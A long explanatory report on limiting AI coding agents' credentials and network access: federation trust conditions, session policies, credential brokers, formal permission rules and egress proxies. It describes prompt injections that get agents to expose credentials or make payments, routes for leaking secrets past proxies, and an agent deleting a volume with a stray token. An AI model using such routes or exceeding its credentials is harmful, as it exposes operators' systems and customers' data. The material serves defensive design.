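The deployment job could use a stored key, but the key would remain valid between deployments. Google adds that after a leak it takes time to find out which workflows use the key. Workload identity federation avoids stored keys. On GitHub Actions, it works as follows:

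1. The deployment job asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow file has to give the job permission to do this.
2. GitHub creates a token that lists facts about the job, such as its repository, branch, environment and run number, and signs it.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider.
4. The cloud provider checks GitHub's signature and the expiry time, then compares the token's audience and subject with conditions the company has set.
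5. If everything matches, the cloud provider returns a short-lived credential with the permissions that the company has attached to those conditions.

The signature proves only that GitHub issued the token. GitHub uses the same issuer address for all its customers, so without further conditions a job in a stranger's repository could pass the check. GitHub therefore tells customers to set at least one condition. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* makes an exception for Microsoft's Azure DevOps, where each customer has a separate issuer address.

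The audience is the service the token is meant for. A service that checks the audience will refuse a token obtained for a different purpose. By default, GitHub sets the audience to the web address of the repository's owner, and GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* suggests using it to admit only one organisation's jobs. However, a job can request a different audience, so a matching audience is weak evidence of where the job came from.

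The subject is better evidence because GitHub assembles it from the job's details. It contains the repository and, if the job uses a GitHub environment (a named deployment target with its own settings), the environment. Otherwise, it contains the repository and either the branch or a note that a pull request started the job.

If a job has permission to request identity tokens, every step in it can request them. The company should therefore give this permission only to the deployment job, and keep agents and tests out of that job. GitHub's example workflow for Google Cloud gives the permission to the whole workflow and saves a credential file on the runner. That is reasonable for the example's single short job, but it would expose the credential to any agent later added to the job.

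### A correct trust condition and one that is too wide

In Google Cloud's notation, a suitable condition for the invoice service's staging deployment is:

`assertion.sub=='repo:example-co@1234/invoice@5678:environment:staging'`

A much wider condition checks only who owns the repository:

`assertion.repository_owner=='example-co'`

The table shows which jobs these conditions admit, along with two that fall between them.

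| What the condition requires | Jobs it admits |
|---|---|
| The company owns the repository | Every job in every company repository, including tests of unreviewed code and agents that sort public issues |
| The company owns the repository, and the branch is main | Every job on the main branch of any company repository |
| The subject is the invoice repository and a pull request | Invoice jobs that a pull request started, unless they use an environment |
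| The subject is the invoice repository and the staging environment | Invoice jobs that use the staging environment, on any branch that the environment allows |

Google Cloud recommends starting with the ownership condition, which keeps other GitHub customers out. It is safe if the company then grants the staging permission only to the invoice deployment's exact subject. If the company grants the permission to every identity that passes the condition, a job for any of the 12 services can deploy the invoice service.

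Google Cloud recommends granting the federated identity direct access to the resource. This removes the need for an impersonation permission like the one that made the Gemini CLI job so powerful. Some Google Cloud services still require the alternative, which is to let the job impersonate a service account.

Even the narrow condition doesn't restrict the branch, because the subject doesn't include the branch when a job uses an environment. An agent whose repository token can edit workflow files could add a job that uses the staging environment and run it from its own branch. GitHub recommends protection rules that limit which branches can deploy to an environment. The company could allow only the main branch, but developers usually want to try a fix in staging before they merge it.

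Another option is to keep the deployment workflow in a separate repository that agents can't change. GitHub can add that workflow's path to the subject, so the cloud provider refuses a job that uses a different one. The agent can still start a staging deployment from its own branch, but it can't choose which steps run with access to the credential.

Another weakness is that names can be reused. Until recently, the subject contained only the names of the organisation and repository, so if a company gave up a name and someone else registered it, the new owner could obtain tokens with the same subject. In *Immutable subject claims for GitHub Actions OIDC tokens*, GitHub (2026) announced that subjects for repositories created after July 15, 2026 would also include permanent ID numbers, like the invented 1234 and 5678 in the example above.

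Older repositories keep the old format until their owners switch to the new one or rename or transfer the repository. The company's 12 existing repositories may therefore still need to switch. The company has to update the matching conditions at the cloud provider at the same time, or deployments will fail.

### Narrowing a role for one session

On AWS, a job takes on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials for a session. The program that requests the session can add a session policy to narrow the role. The session's permissions are then:

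E = (R ∩ S) − D

Here R is what the role's policy permits, S is what the session policy permits, and D is anything another policy explicitly denies. An action is allowed only if it is in both R and S and not in D.

Suppose the company has a role that can update or delete the invoice service and read its logs. The session policy for a deployment leaves out permission to delete the service. A company-wide rule also denies agents access to the logs, because they contain customers' names.

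| Permission | In the role | In the session policy | Explicitly denied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the service | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Read its logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete the service | Yes | No | No | Refused |

A session policy can't grant a permission that the role lacks, such as permission to change a database. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which a role can read, write and delete stored files, but the session policy removes the permission to delete them.

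The formula has an exception on AWS, where some resources have their own policies that can grant access to a particular session by name. The session policy does not limit that grant, although an explicit denial still blocks it. The company should check for such grants on anything important, especially its backup storage.

A greater risk is that session policies are optional. If an agent requests the session itself, it can leave out the policy and receive all of the role's permissions. The agent's previous permissions don't limit the session, because AWS considers only the role's permissions once the session begins. A session policy therefore protects the company only if a trusted program outside the agent's reach requests the session. That program can pass the narrowed credential to the agent or, as a credential broker does, use it on the agent's behalf.

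A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub, and whoever requests a token for it can limit the token to chosen repositories and permissions. If the request doesn't specify them, the token covers every repository and permission the app has. Google Cloud can derive a narrower token from an existing one, but Google Cloud's *Token types* lists this only for stored files, so for deployments there the company would need a separate identity with its own narrow permissions for each target.

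### How long credentials last

All three providers use one hour as the usual lifetime, but they differ in how far a customer can change it.

| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | The role's own limit, from 1 to 12 hours |
| Google Cloud service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 12 hours if an organisation policy allows it |
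| GitHub App token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

According to AWS, the AWS figures apply both to jobs that log in through federation and to jobs that already have an AWS identity. On Google Cloud, a token that a job gets directly through federation expires at the same time as the identity token the job exchanged for it.

The company has to request the shorter lifetime. With the default lifetime of one hour, its 40 daily staging credentials would add up to 40 target-hours a day instead of 10.

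The deployment credential can have the shortest lifetime if the company issues it after the tests have passed. An agent may work on the invoice bug for three hours, but the deployment takes only a few minutes, so a credential issued at the start of the task would have to last for hours and would sit unused for most of that time. The agent needs the repository token throughout the task. A GitHub App token expires after an hour, so something outside the sandbox has to renew it every hour and stop when the task ends.

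An expiry time is also the only sure way to end some credentials. Google Cloud can't revoke service account tokens or federated tokens. If one leaks, the company has to remove permissions from the identity behind it, which interrupts every other job that uses that identity.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

When an agent uses a developer's login, the cloud provider's log names the developer for anything the agent deploys, so after an incident nobody can tell from the log which of them deployed the service. If each agent has its own identity, the log can show which agent acted, and the company can record which developer asked it to.

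A separate identity also lets the company shut out a misbehaving agent without locking out the developer during an outage. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises organisations to decide in advance whether an agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need new approval if the developer leaves while the agent is still working on their tasks (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

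The agent can also have narrower rights than the developer it works for. A senior developer may need to deploy all 12 services and repair production at night, but an agent fixing invoice totals doesn't. If both use the same login, the company can't restrict the agent without restricting the developer. Bengio and colleagues describe a growing preference for credentials that identify both the agent and the user it acts for, so that the agent no longer appears to be the user.

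Creating a permanent account for each task would be excessive, since 40 tasks a day would mean 14,600 new accounts a year. The company can instead give each kind of agent a lasting identity and record the task alongside it. GitHub's identity tokens already contain the run number and the account that started the workflow, so the company can trace a deployment to a single run if it stores those details.

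### One repository and an agent-only key

*Sandboxing coding agents* (Lee, 2026) describes how Micah Lee set up Claude Code in Docker Sandboxes in August 2026 with a GitHub token that covered one test repository. The token let the agent change code, issues and pull requests there, but only read build results, commit statuses and basic project information.

Lee also created a key that only agents use to sign their commits, which are recorded changes to the code. Lee registered it on GitHub only for signing, because a login key would have given access to every repository in the account. The agent's commits have the author name "Micah Lee (agent)". In a test, the agent created a signed commit and opened a pull request in 30 seconds without asking for any permissions.

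The signature is stronger evidence than the author name. The agent can change the name in a settings file inside the sandbox, but it cannot sign with Lee's personal key because the sandbox has no access to that key.

This separates the identities only partially. The GitHub token still belongs to Lee's account, so GitHub attributes the agent's pull requests to Lee. Lee also ran two sandboxes with the same token and signing key, so neither shows which agent made a change. If one agent misbehaved, revoking the token would stop both. A GitHub App with a separate token for each sandbox would solve this but would take more setup.

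For a personal project, these gaps are minor, and the main benefit is that a misled agent can damage only one repository. A company needs the fuller version because several developers may have agents working on the same code, and someone has to be accountable for each change.

### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies have not settled how long an agent's identity should last. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether the details of an agent's identity should stay fixed or depend on the task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents.

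Much of the work reuses older technology. Drawing on the public comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards for logins and workload identity to agents instead of designing new protocols. The group that wrote it includes staff of AWS, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has taken up the draft in its working group on workload identity. The text can still change, so companies that deploy agents today have to rely on the federation and token features their providers already offer.

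Identifying an agent can also affect the people it acts for, a question Flanagan (2026) raises in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* This is a small concern inside the invented company, because its logs should connect each deployment to a developer anyway. It would matter more if the agent presented the same identity to outside websites, which could use it to track one person's activity.

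### Fixed permissions or permissions for each task

A company can set an agent's permissions once or base them on each task. Bengio and colleagues recommend tying them to the current task and adjusting them as the task changes. They report that Google also wants permissions to follow the task and the user's current intent. OpenAI's guidance, as they describe it, permanently bars the agent from some actions and requires a person to authorise certain others.

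The argument for Google's position is that a fixed role has to cover every task the agent may receive. If the agent may be asked to deploy any of the 12 services to staging, its role has to allow all 12 targets, even though each task uses one. If the next task is only to explain why a page is slow, the agent needs to read logs and doesn't need permission to deploy anything.

Fixed permissions are easier to check than permissions created for each task. The company can review one role before the agent starts, test it and notice when it changes, whereas 40 tasks a day would produce 40 sets of permissions. A fixed role also can't be altered by text in a bug report. If a model sets the permissions after reading the report, a prompt injection could cause it to grant more than the task needs.

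Limiting a credential to one task is hard when the request is vague. Suppose a developer writes only, "Customers say billing is broken, please sort it out." The fault could be in the invoice service, the payment service or a database. A model could guess which from the customers' messages, but then people outside the company would help decide what the agent can do. Bengio and colleagues mention research on translating permissions written in ordinary language into enforceable access rules, but here the developer hasn't stated a limit to translate.

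The company should therefore set the initial scope from information that outsiders can't change, such as the repository where the developer started the task and the type of task they selected. For the billing request, the agent might start with permission to read the invoice code and use its staging environment. If it traces the fault to the payment service, it can ask for access to that service, and the developer or a fixed company rule determines whether the agent gets it. Bengio and colleagues make the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, responsible for setting up such approval points.

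The two approaches also work well together. On AWS, the company can write a fixed role that covers staging and excludes deletion, then derive a session policy from each task. The session gets only the permissions that both the role and the policy allow, so a mistake in the derived policy can never give the agent more access than the fixed role does. For example, if the role limits the agent to 12 staging targets, a bad derivation might expose all 12 but not production. The drawback is that a derived policy can also be too narrow, and the task then fails even though the role would have allowed it.

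### Where narrow credentials fall short

A short credential lifetime would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, so the company should first remove unnecessary actions and resources from the credential's scope and then shorten its lifetime.

Permissions are also coarser than tasks. GitHub can limit a token to the invoice repository but not to the code that calculates totals, so the agent could use the same token to alter the tax rules. Likewise, the deployment permission lets the agent deploy a faulty image as well as a correct one. The company still has to check what the agent did within a credential's scope.

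Permissions that are too narrow also cause trouble. Suppose one in ten of the company's 40 daily tasks fails because a permission is missing, and each failure takes a developer 20 minutes to fix. That is 80 minutes of lost work a day, and granting a broad role would end the interruptions. Bengio and colleagues cite Huawei Cloud's advice to people who run the agent OpenClaw "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

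The company can make adding a missing permission quicker than granting a broad role. The cloud provider's log usually shows which action the provider refused, so an administrator can allow that action for that service without changing the rest of the role. For an urgent problem, the administrator can issue a broader credential that expires after an hour, so nobody has to remember to remove an extra role from the agent's identity.

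## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

An agent can use a credential without holding it if a credential broker keeps the secret outside the sandbox and adds it only to requests that the broker approves. Otherwise, code in the sandbox can copy the credential, even one that covers a single service for 15 minutes, and whoever receives the copy can use it from elsewhere until it expires. Many outside services issue only long-lived keys, and Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a thief can keep using a copied key long after the sandbox has stopped.

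### One request through a broker

Suppose the invoice bug overcharged some customers, and the developer asks the agent to refund them through an outside payment company. The payment company accepts any refund request that carries the invented company's key. To refund $40 on one invoice, the agent writes a short script that contains a placeholder instead of the key. The placeholder is a meaningless string stored in an environment variable in the sandbox.

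| Step | What happens | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Send | The script sends the request with the placeholder | The request, without the key |
| Intercept | The broker receives the request and decrypts it | Nothing |
| Check | The broker compares the destination and action with its rules | An error if the broker refuses |
| Add the key | The broker swaps the placeholder for the key and encrypts the request again | Nothing |
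| Act | The payment company checks the key and makes the refund | Nothing |
| Reply | The broker removes any credentials from the reply and passes it on | The refund's number and status |

The broker can decrypt the request because the sandbox trusts a certificate the broker controls. Some brokers need no placeholder. With Cloudflare's sandboxes (2026), an agent can send a plain request, and code outside the sandbox attaches the credential.

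An agent may have other tools that bypass the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a prototype broker, notes that these tools can't reach secrets that exist only at the broker.

Brokers differ most in how much they check. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a strict one. It limits where a request can go, whether it can read, create or delete something, how large it can be, what form its content can take, and how many calls the agent can make. It also rejects requests that contain their own login details. In scripted tests, prompts that asked for a web service's key obtained it every time from two systems that gave the agent the key, and never from CapSeal. With local test servers, the broker raised the median request time from 0.16 to 0.31 milliseconds. A distant broker would add more delay.

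In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. A script in the sandbox logged in to GitHub, but they found no key in its environment variables, the usual credential files or the request as the script had prepared it. Three outside services that send back whatever they receive returned no key either. All 16 checks went as expected, but a connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The checks did not cover redirects or a hostile service at an approved address, so they show that the broker works in ordinary use but not how well it would resist an attack.

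### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, all of an agent's parts originally shared one container. A prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment was enough to expose the credentials there, and an attacker could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. The session was also lost if the container failed, and engineers looking for the cause had to open a shell in a container that often held customer data.

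The design that Anthropic published in April 2026 separates three parts:

- The control loop, which Anthropic calls the harness, calls the model and passes its tool requests to the right place.
- The sandbox runs the agent's code and contains the files it edits.
- The session log records every event in order, and the other parts can add to it but not rewrite it.

The control loop calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the loop passes the error to Claude, which can try again in a new sandbox. If the loop itself fails, a new loop reads the session log and continues from the last event.

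Anthropic keeps credentials outside the sandbox. During setup, it uses a Git repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox and connects the token to the local Git settings, so the agent can download and upload changes without handling the token. For other tools, such as a chat service, Anthropic keeps the customer's tokens in a vault. Claude calls the tool through a proxy, which uses a token for the session to fetch the matching credential from the vault and then contacts the outside service, without the control loop ever receiving the credential.

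The April description does not explain where the repository token stays after setup. When a token is part of a repository's address, Git normally stores it in a file in the project folder, where an agent could read it. Google's issue-sorting workflow had a similar problem. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) describes keeping GitHub tokens in the vault too, with a proxy that decrypts them only when needed.

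The separation also made agents respond sooner. The median wait for the first text fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. In the old design, every session had to start a container and copy the repository before the model could begin, even if the agent never ran code. Now the model starts at once, and a session waits for a sandbox only if it needs one.

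Anthropic has not published the waits in seconds, but a median wait of ten seconds, for example, would have fallen to about four. The gain came from moving the control loop out of the container, so a company that only adds a broker to its existing setup is unlikely to see it. An agent fixing the invoice bug still needs its sandbox before it can run a test, so the whole task may not finish much earlier.

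### Brokers from OpenAI, Vercel and Docker

In its September 2026 guidance, OpenAI recommends using a credential broker wherever possible. It warns that even a key from a secrets manager is exposed to the agent's code once the key is in the environment. One key must still be in the environment, because the sandbox uses it to connect to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments, so a thief could not use it to run models at the customer's expense.

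Anthropic calls narrow keys an obvious precaution but is more sceptical of them, because they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that assumption may fail as models improve. The two positions are compatible, since a company can put most keys behind a broker and narrow the few that must stay inside the agent's environment.

For sandboxes on its own servers, OpenAI provides a vault and a proxy that replaces placeholders with the real secrets. The customer writes one list of hosts that the sandbox can contact and another of hosts that can receive a particular secret. In the refund task, the payment company would be on both lists and the package registry only on the first. If hostile code sent the placeholder to the registry, the registry would receive a useless string.

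The hosting company Vercel adds credentials at the network boundary. Its firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, and writes the key into approved requests as they leave. It also overwrites any login header set by the agent's code, which prevents the code from substituting another credential, according to *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026). Otherwise, hostile code could use an attacker's key to send the company's data to the attacker's account at the same payment company.

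According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a rule only selects which requests get the credential. Other requests to the same domain still go through without it, unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy for agents on a developer's computer. GitHub's agent workflows also use such a proxy to hold the key for calling the model.

| System | What the agent's code sends | What the customer can restrict |
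|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults | Placeholder | Hosts, and whether the secret can go in the header or the body |
| OpenAI's vaults | Placeholder | Hosts, over encrypted connections only |
| Vercel's firewall | Request without a key | Domain, path, method, query and headers |
| Docker Sandboxes | Dummy value | Domains |
| CapSeal (prototype) | Reference to a permission | Host, path, method, size, form of the content and number of calls |

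Placeholders don't work for every kind of login. Programs sign AWS requests using a secret key, and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* notes that a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. If the invented company deploys to AWS, its agent can't use a placeholder to do so. OpenAI advises customers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. Vercel's firewall can't add passwords to PostgreSQL connections, so the test database's password would have to stay in the sandbox. That is acceptable if the database contains only invented data.

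Replies can also bring secrets into the sandbox. Anthropic's vaults replace placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a service answers a login with a temporary token, the agent can read it. Docker hides these tokens by default, but a kit (a packaged agent configuration) can turn this off.

The brokers also handle replaced keys differently. Anthropic's running sessions pick up the new key, while OpenAI's existing sandboxes keep the old one until the customer starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault does not cancel it at the service that issued it, so after a leak the company also has to revoke the key at the payment company.

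### A formal rule for credentials

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, turn the idea of using a credential without reading it into a rule that software can check. Their design, published in April 2026, has a permission called Visible, which lets a program refer to something without seeing its contents. For every credential e, the agent has this permission and no other:

P(e, Agent) = {Visible}

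Another rule covers code that the agent downloads. ClawLess runs that code in an inner sandbox with its own permissions, while a monitor enforces the limits on both the agent and the sandbox. For everything on the system, the permissions must satisfy:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

The symbol ⊆ means the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left. A downloaded script can therefore never read a credential that the agent can't read.

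A solver, a program that tests logical statements, checks whether a proposed configuration obeys the rules. If a developer gives the sandbox Read permission on the payment key but gives the agent only Visible, the solver reports a violation because the sandbox has a permission that the agent lacks.

The solver checks only the configuration, not whether the monitor enforces it correctly or whether someone has labelled every credential as such. If a developer pastes the payment key into a test file, the rule doesn't protect it there. Lu and colleagues assume that an agent will eventually turn malicious and can attack any security mechanism, but they also assume that the monitor and the hardware have no flaws. They acknowledge that no such software or hardware exists. They report no tests of ClawLess's security or speed. They also don't describe a component that puts the credential into a request,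 so an agent under this rule would still need a broker.

ClawLess can also make permissions depend on earlier actions. In one example, an agent that has read a sensitive file can no longer send anything out. This would prevent many leaks, but it would also stop the refund task, because the agent has to read customers' invoices before it contacts the payment company.

### Theft and misuse

A broker keeps the agent from stealing the payment key, but the agent can still use the key to refund the wrong customer. Ubl and Arora acknowledge this limit in Vercel's own system. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The risk that code finds a credential in its environment fell from 20 to 4, while the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the difference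 makes sense because a broker does not change what the service lets the key do.

At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the stray token out of the file where the agent found it. But if the company had let the agent use that token through the broker without further limits, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

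The company can prevent much of this by limiting the method, the resource and the amount. For example, its broker could let the agent only create refunds, and only for invoices on a list the billing staff prepared, with a maximum of $50 per invoice and 20 refunds a day.

| Request | Broker's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's account | Refuse | The agent may only create refunds |
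| Refund $40 on an invoice the bug did not affect | Refuse | The invoice is not on the list |
| Refund $4,000 on an affected invoice | Refuse | The amount is above $50 |
| Refund $40 on an invoice with a $4 overcharge | Allow | The request meets every limit |

The last refund is wrong, but it has the same form as a correct one, so these limits can't stop it. A misled agent could send 20 such requests a day and cost the company up to $1,000 each day. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but slow down legitimate refunds, which already take 15 days for 300 affected customers at 20 a day. Allowing all 300 in one day would raise the possible loss for that day to $15,000.

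A better solution is to have the agent send only the invoice number, not the amount, and a program outside the sandbox could calculate the overcharge. That program should not use the agent's new code for invoice totals until someone has reviewed that code. Ubl and Arora give similar advice for customer support, where a tool fixed to one customer's data is safer than one that accepts any customer number, because a prompt injection could change the number.

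Limits on method and path also depend on how the service organises its requests. Railway's API receives all operations at one address, so a broker has to read a request's content to tell a domain change from a volume deletion. Vercel's built-in rules don't examine the content, so a customer who needs that check has to forward requests to its own proxy.

For remote logins over SSH, Docker lets programs in the sandbox ask the developer's computer to sign with a key that the programs can't copy. Jin and colleagues reject this approach because it is hard to limit what the agent does with the signatures. CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself, but only if the command matches an approved pattern.

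Even a correct refund can leak data. Suppose each refund includes a message that the customer will read. A misled agent could put another customer's address in that message, and the request would still have a permitted method, invoice and amount. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders.

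Tran-Truong and colleagues' monitor gives each agent a set of permissions, and an agent can pass on only a narrower set to another agent. This would have stopped the payment in the inbox example if the first agent had only had permission to read. In tests with hostile instructions, one model attempted the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a separate study of 90 longer runs, it reduced the leak rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed their tasks. They therefore recommend combining permissions with checks on content. For refunds, the company could avoid the problem more simply by sending every customer the same fixed message.

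### The broker as a target

A broker gathers secrets that would otherwise be spread across many machines. If the invented company's broker holds the payment key, the repository tokens and credentials for all 24 deployment targets, a compromise of the broker exposes everything those secrets can reach. Jin and colleagues call CapSeal's broker a high-value target and do not claim to protect it from someone with administrator rights on its machine. They suggest having it handle secrets inside a protected area of the processor. Such stores do get attacked. In June 2024, according to Kenney and colleagues, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had saved for their hosted applications, and advised those affected to replace them.

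A broker would be a less valuable target if it had only one task's credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026) places a broker beside each agent at a healthcare company, but each broker has the full set of keys, so the separation alone does not reduce what an attacker could gain by compromising one. Docker makes a stored service key available to all new sandboxes by default, but a developer can restrict it to one sandbox. Docker's instructions also include steps for connecting the developer's existing GitHub login, which may give access to far more than the task needs.

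Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes recorded which destinations a developer had approved for a credential but, until a fix in November 2026, did not enforce that list for third-party kits. A broker must therefore check the destination every time it adds a secret. A company can test this with a dummy key and a server it controls that is not on the approved list.

The company should also run separate brokers for staging and production, and keep the agents' code and packages off both machines. If a broker requests short-lived deployment credentials instead of storing permanent ones, an intruder who copied its disk would find fewer usable secrets. However, an intruder who controlled the running broker could still request new credentials. The company's emergency account should work without the brokers, so that urgent repairs are possible when a broker is down.

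## How is outbound network traffic restricted, and where do the restrictions fail?

A credential broker checks only the requests that reach it. Code in the sandbox can also try to contact other addresses, for example to send the invoice service's source code to a stranger or download a program that nobody has reviewed. Egress control restricts which outside addresses a workload can contact and what it can send to them.

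### What happens in an outbound connection

Suppose the agent fixing the invoice bug installs a package from the npm registry. Its package tool looks up the registry's numeric address through a name server and connects to it. While the tool and the registry establish encryption keys, the tool usually sends the registry's name unencrypted, because one address may serve many sites. The tool then encrypts and sends the whole request, which contains a method (GET to fetch data, POST to submit it), a path and sometimes further content.

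| Step | What is visible from outside the sandbox | Control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The site's name | A name server that answers only for approved sites | Code may already have the numeric address |
| Connection | Numeric address and port | Firewall rules | Unrelated sites can share an address, and addresses change |
| Encryption | Usually the site's name | A proxy with an allowlist of names | The proxy can't see what the code sends |
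| Request | Method, path and content, after decryption | A proxy that decrypts | The proxy handles every secret in readable form |

A sandbox with no route out can't complete any of these steps. If the sandbox needs some access, operators usually block all direct connections except one to a proxy, a program that checks an allowlist and then contacts the outside site on the sandbox's behalf. Name lookups should also go through the proxy, because code can put a little data in the names it looks up, and the lookup sends that data out.

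Anthropic's Managed Agents combines these controls. Pluto Security, which tested the service from inside a sandbox, reported in April 2026 that programs there couldn't look up domain names themselves, that a firewall blocked direct connections, and that a proxy checked every request. The testers tried several ways around the proxy, and none worked.

### Reading the name or reading the request

A proxy that leaves the encryption intact can read little more than the destination's name and the amount of data. It can allow or block connections to GitHub, but it can't distinguish a developer's download from an upload of the company's code. Its advantage is that someone who breaks into the proxy can't read the traffic.

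A proxy that decrypts requests can allow downloads from GitHub and block uploads. The sandbox has to trust a certificate that the proxy controls, the same arrangement a credential broker uses. Programs that accept only the site's own certificate stop working. The company that runs the proxy can also read all the traffic it decrypts, and Pluto Security notes that for Managed Agents this company is Anthropic. The proxy still can't interpret data that hostile code scrambled before sending.

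If the only permitted destination is a server inside the company, checking the server's name is enough. Decrypting the traffic is worth the effort when the allowlist includes sites where outsiders have accounts.

### Installing one package under three policies

Suppose the invoice fix needs a newer version of a library that rounds currency amounts. The company could block the sandbox's network access, limit it to a package mirror (an internal server that keeps copies of public packages), or limit it to an allowlist of public registries.

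| | No network | Internal mirror | Allowlist of public registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent install the library? | Only if the image already contains it | Yes, if the mirror offers that version | Yes |
| Where could a hostile package send data? | Nowhere directly, though data could be in the exported change | To the mirror | To any permitted site |
| Who decides which versions are available? | Whoever builds the image | Whoever runs the mirror | Anyone who publishes to the registry |
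| What does it cost? | Delays when a package is missing | A server to maintain and protect | Little |

With no network access, a task that needs a new package stops until someone adds the package to the image. If four of the company's 40 daily tasks need one and each rebuild takes 15 minutes, the agents wait a total of an hour a day.

A mirror avoids most of those delays, and the company can set it to hold back new versions. The unauthorised release of Cline's command-line program was available for about eight hours, so a mirror that waits three days before offering a new version would not have supplied it. The same rule delays urgent security fixes by three days unless someone makes an exception. If the mirror fetches packages from the internet on request, a flaw in the mirror can let any sandbox that uses it reach the internet.

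An allowlist of package registries is the easiest restriction to set up, but it lets the agent download malicious packages as soon as someone publishes them. A malicious package's installation script then runs in a sandbox that can contact every site on the list.

### Codex's settings for domains and methods

Codex cloud blocks internet access by default once its setup phase ends. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a customer who turns access on for the agent can start with an empty allowlist or a preset one called "Common dependencies", or can leave access unrestricted. The preset's 71 domains include package registries, google.com, azure.com and several sites where anyone can publish code. The invoice service would need only a few of these, so the company should start with the empty list and add npm's domains. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error.

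The customer can also limit requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which normally fetch information. This blocks methods such as POST and DELETE, which submit or change information. Secure connections encrypt the method, so a proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply this rule. OpenAI sends all of Codex cloud's outbound traffic through a proxy.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a bug report that asks the agent to run a script, which sends the description of the latest code change to an outside server. An allowlist blocks the request because the server isn't on the list, and the method restriction blocks it because the script submits data. If the script sent the data to a permitted code-hosting site instead, only the method restriction would block it.

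Even with POST blocked, an agent can change data on some sites just by fetching a page, as Anthropic warns in its documentation for Managed Agents. The agent could also leak a short secret, such as a cloud key, by including it in the address of a page it fetches, although an attacker would then need some way to read the receiving site's records. Blocking POST also breaks some legitimate tools, including security checks that send a registry the list of installed packages.

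### Defaults in current products

| Product | Agent's network access by default | Access outside that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | None | Setup scripts have full access |
| Claude Code cloud | Allowlist of registries, GitHub and cloud providers' tools | GitHub and connected services use separate routes |
| Managed Agents | Unrestricted in Pluto Security's April 2026 report | Some Anthropic hosts stay reachable in limited mode |

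Claude Code's cloud version has four network access levels: none, the default allowlist, a custom list and full access. Anthropic notes that "none" still allows connections to its own model service. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as a company's chat system, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so the allowlist doesn't cover them. Administrators also can't impose one allowlist on every developer's environments, so a developer who finds the shared environment too restrictive can create a personal one with full access.

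For Managed Agents, Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* now recommends limited network access unless an agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance. Its example still used unrestricted access in June 2026, but the November version uses limited access with package registries allowed. Limited access with no other settings blocks all outside hosts. Anthropic doesn't state there which mode applies when a customer omits the setting, so the unrestricted default reported in April may still apply. A company can avoid relying on the default by always setting a mode explicitly and testing it with a request to a site that should be blocked.

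The customer's list may not include every host the sandbox can reach. Pluto Security found six additional Anthropic hosts in the effective allowlist, including a staging server. The list also applies to the agent's web search and page-fetching tools, which run on Anthropic's servers, so all code in the sandbox can reach any site the customer adds for those tools.

### Why a permitted site can still be a way out

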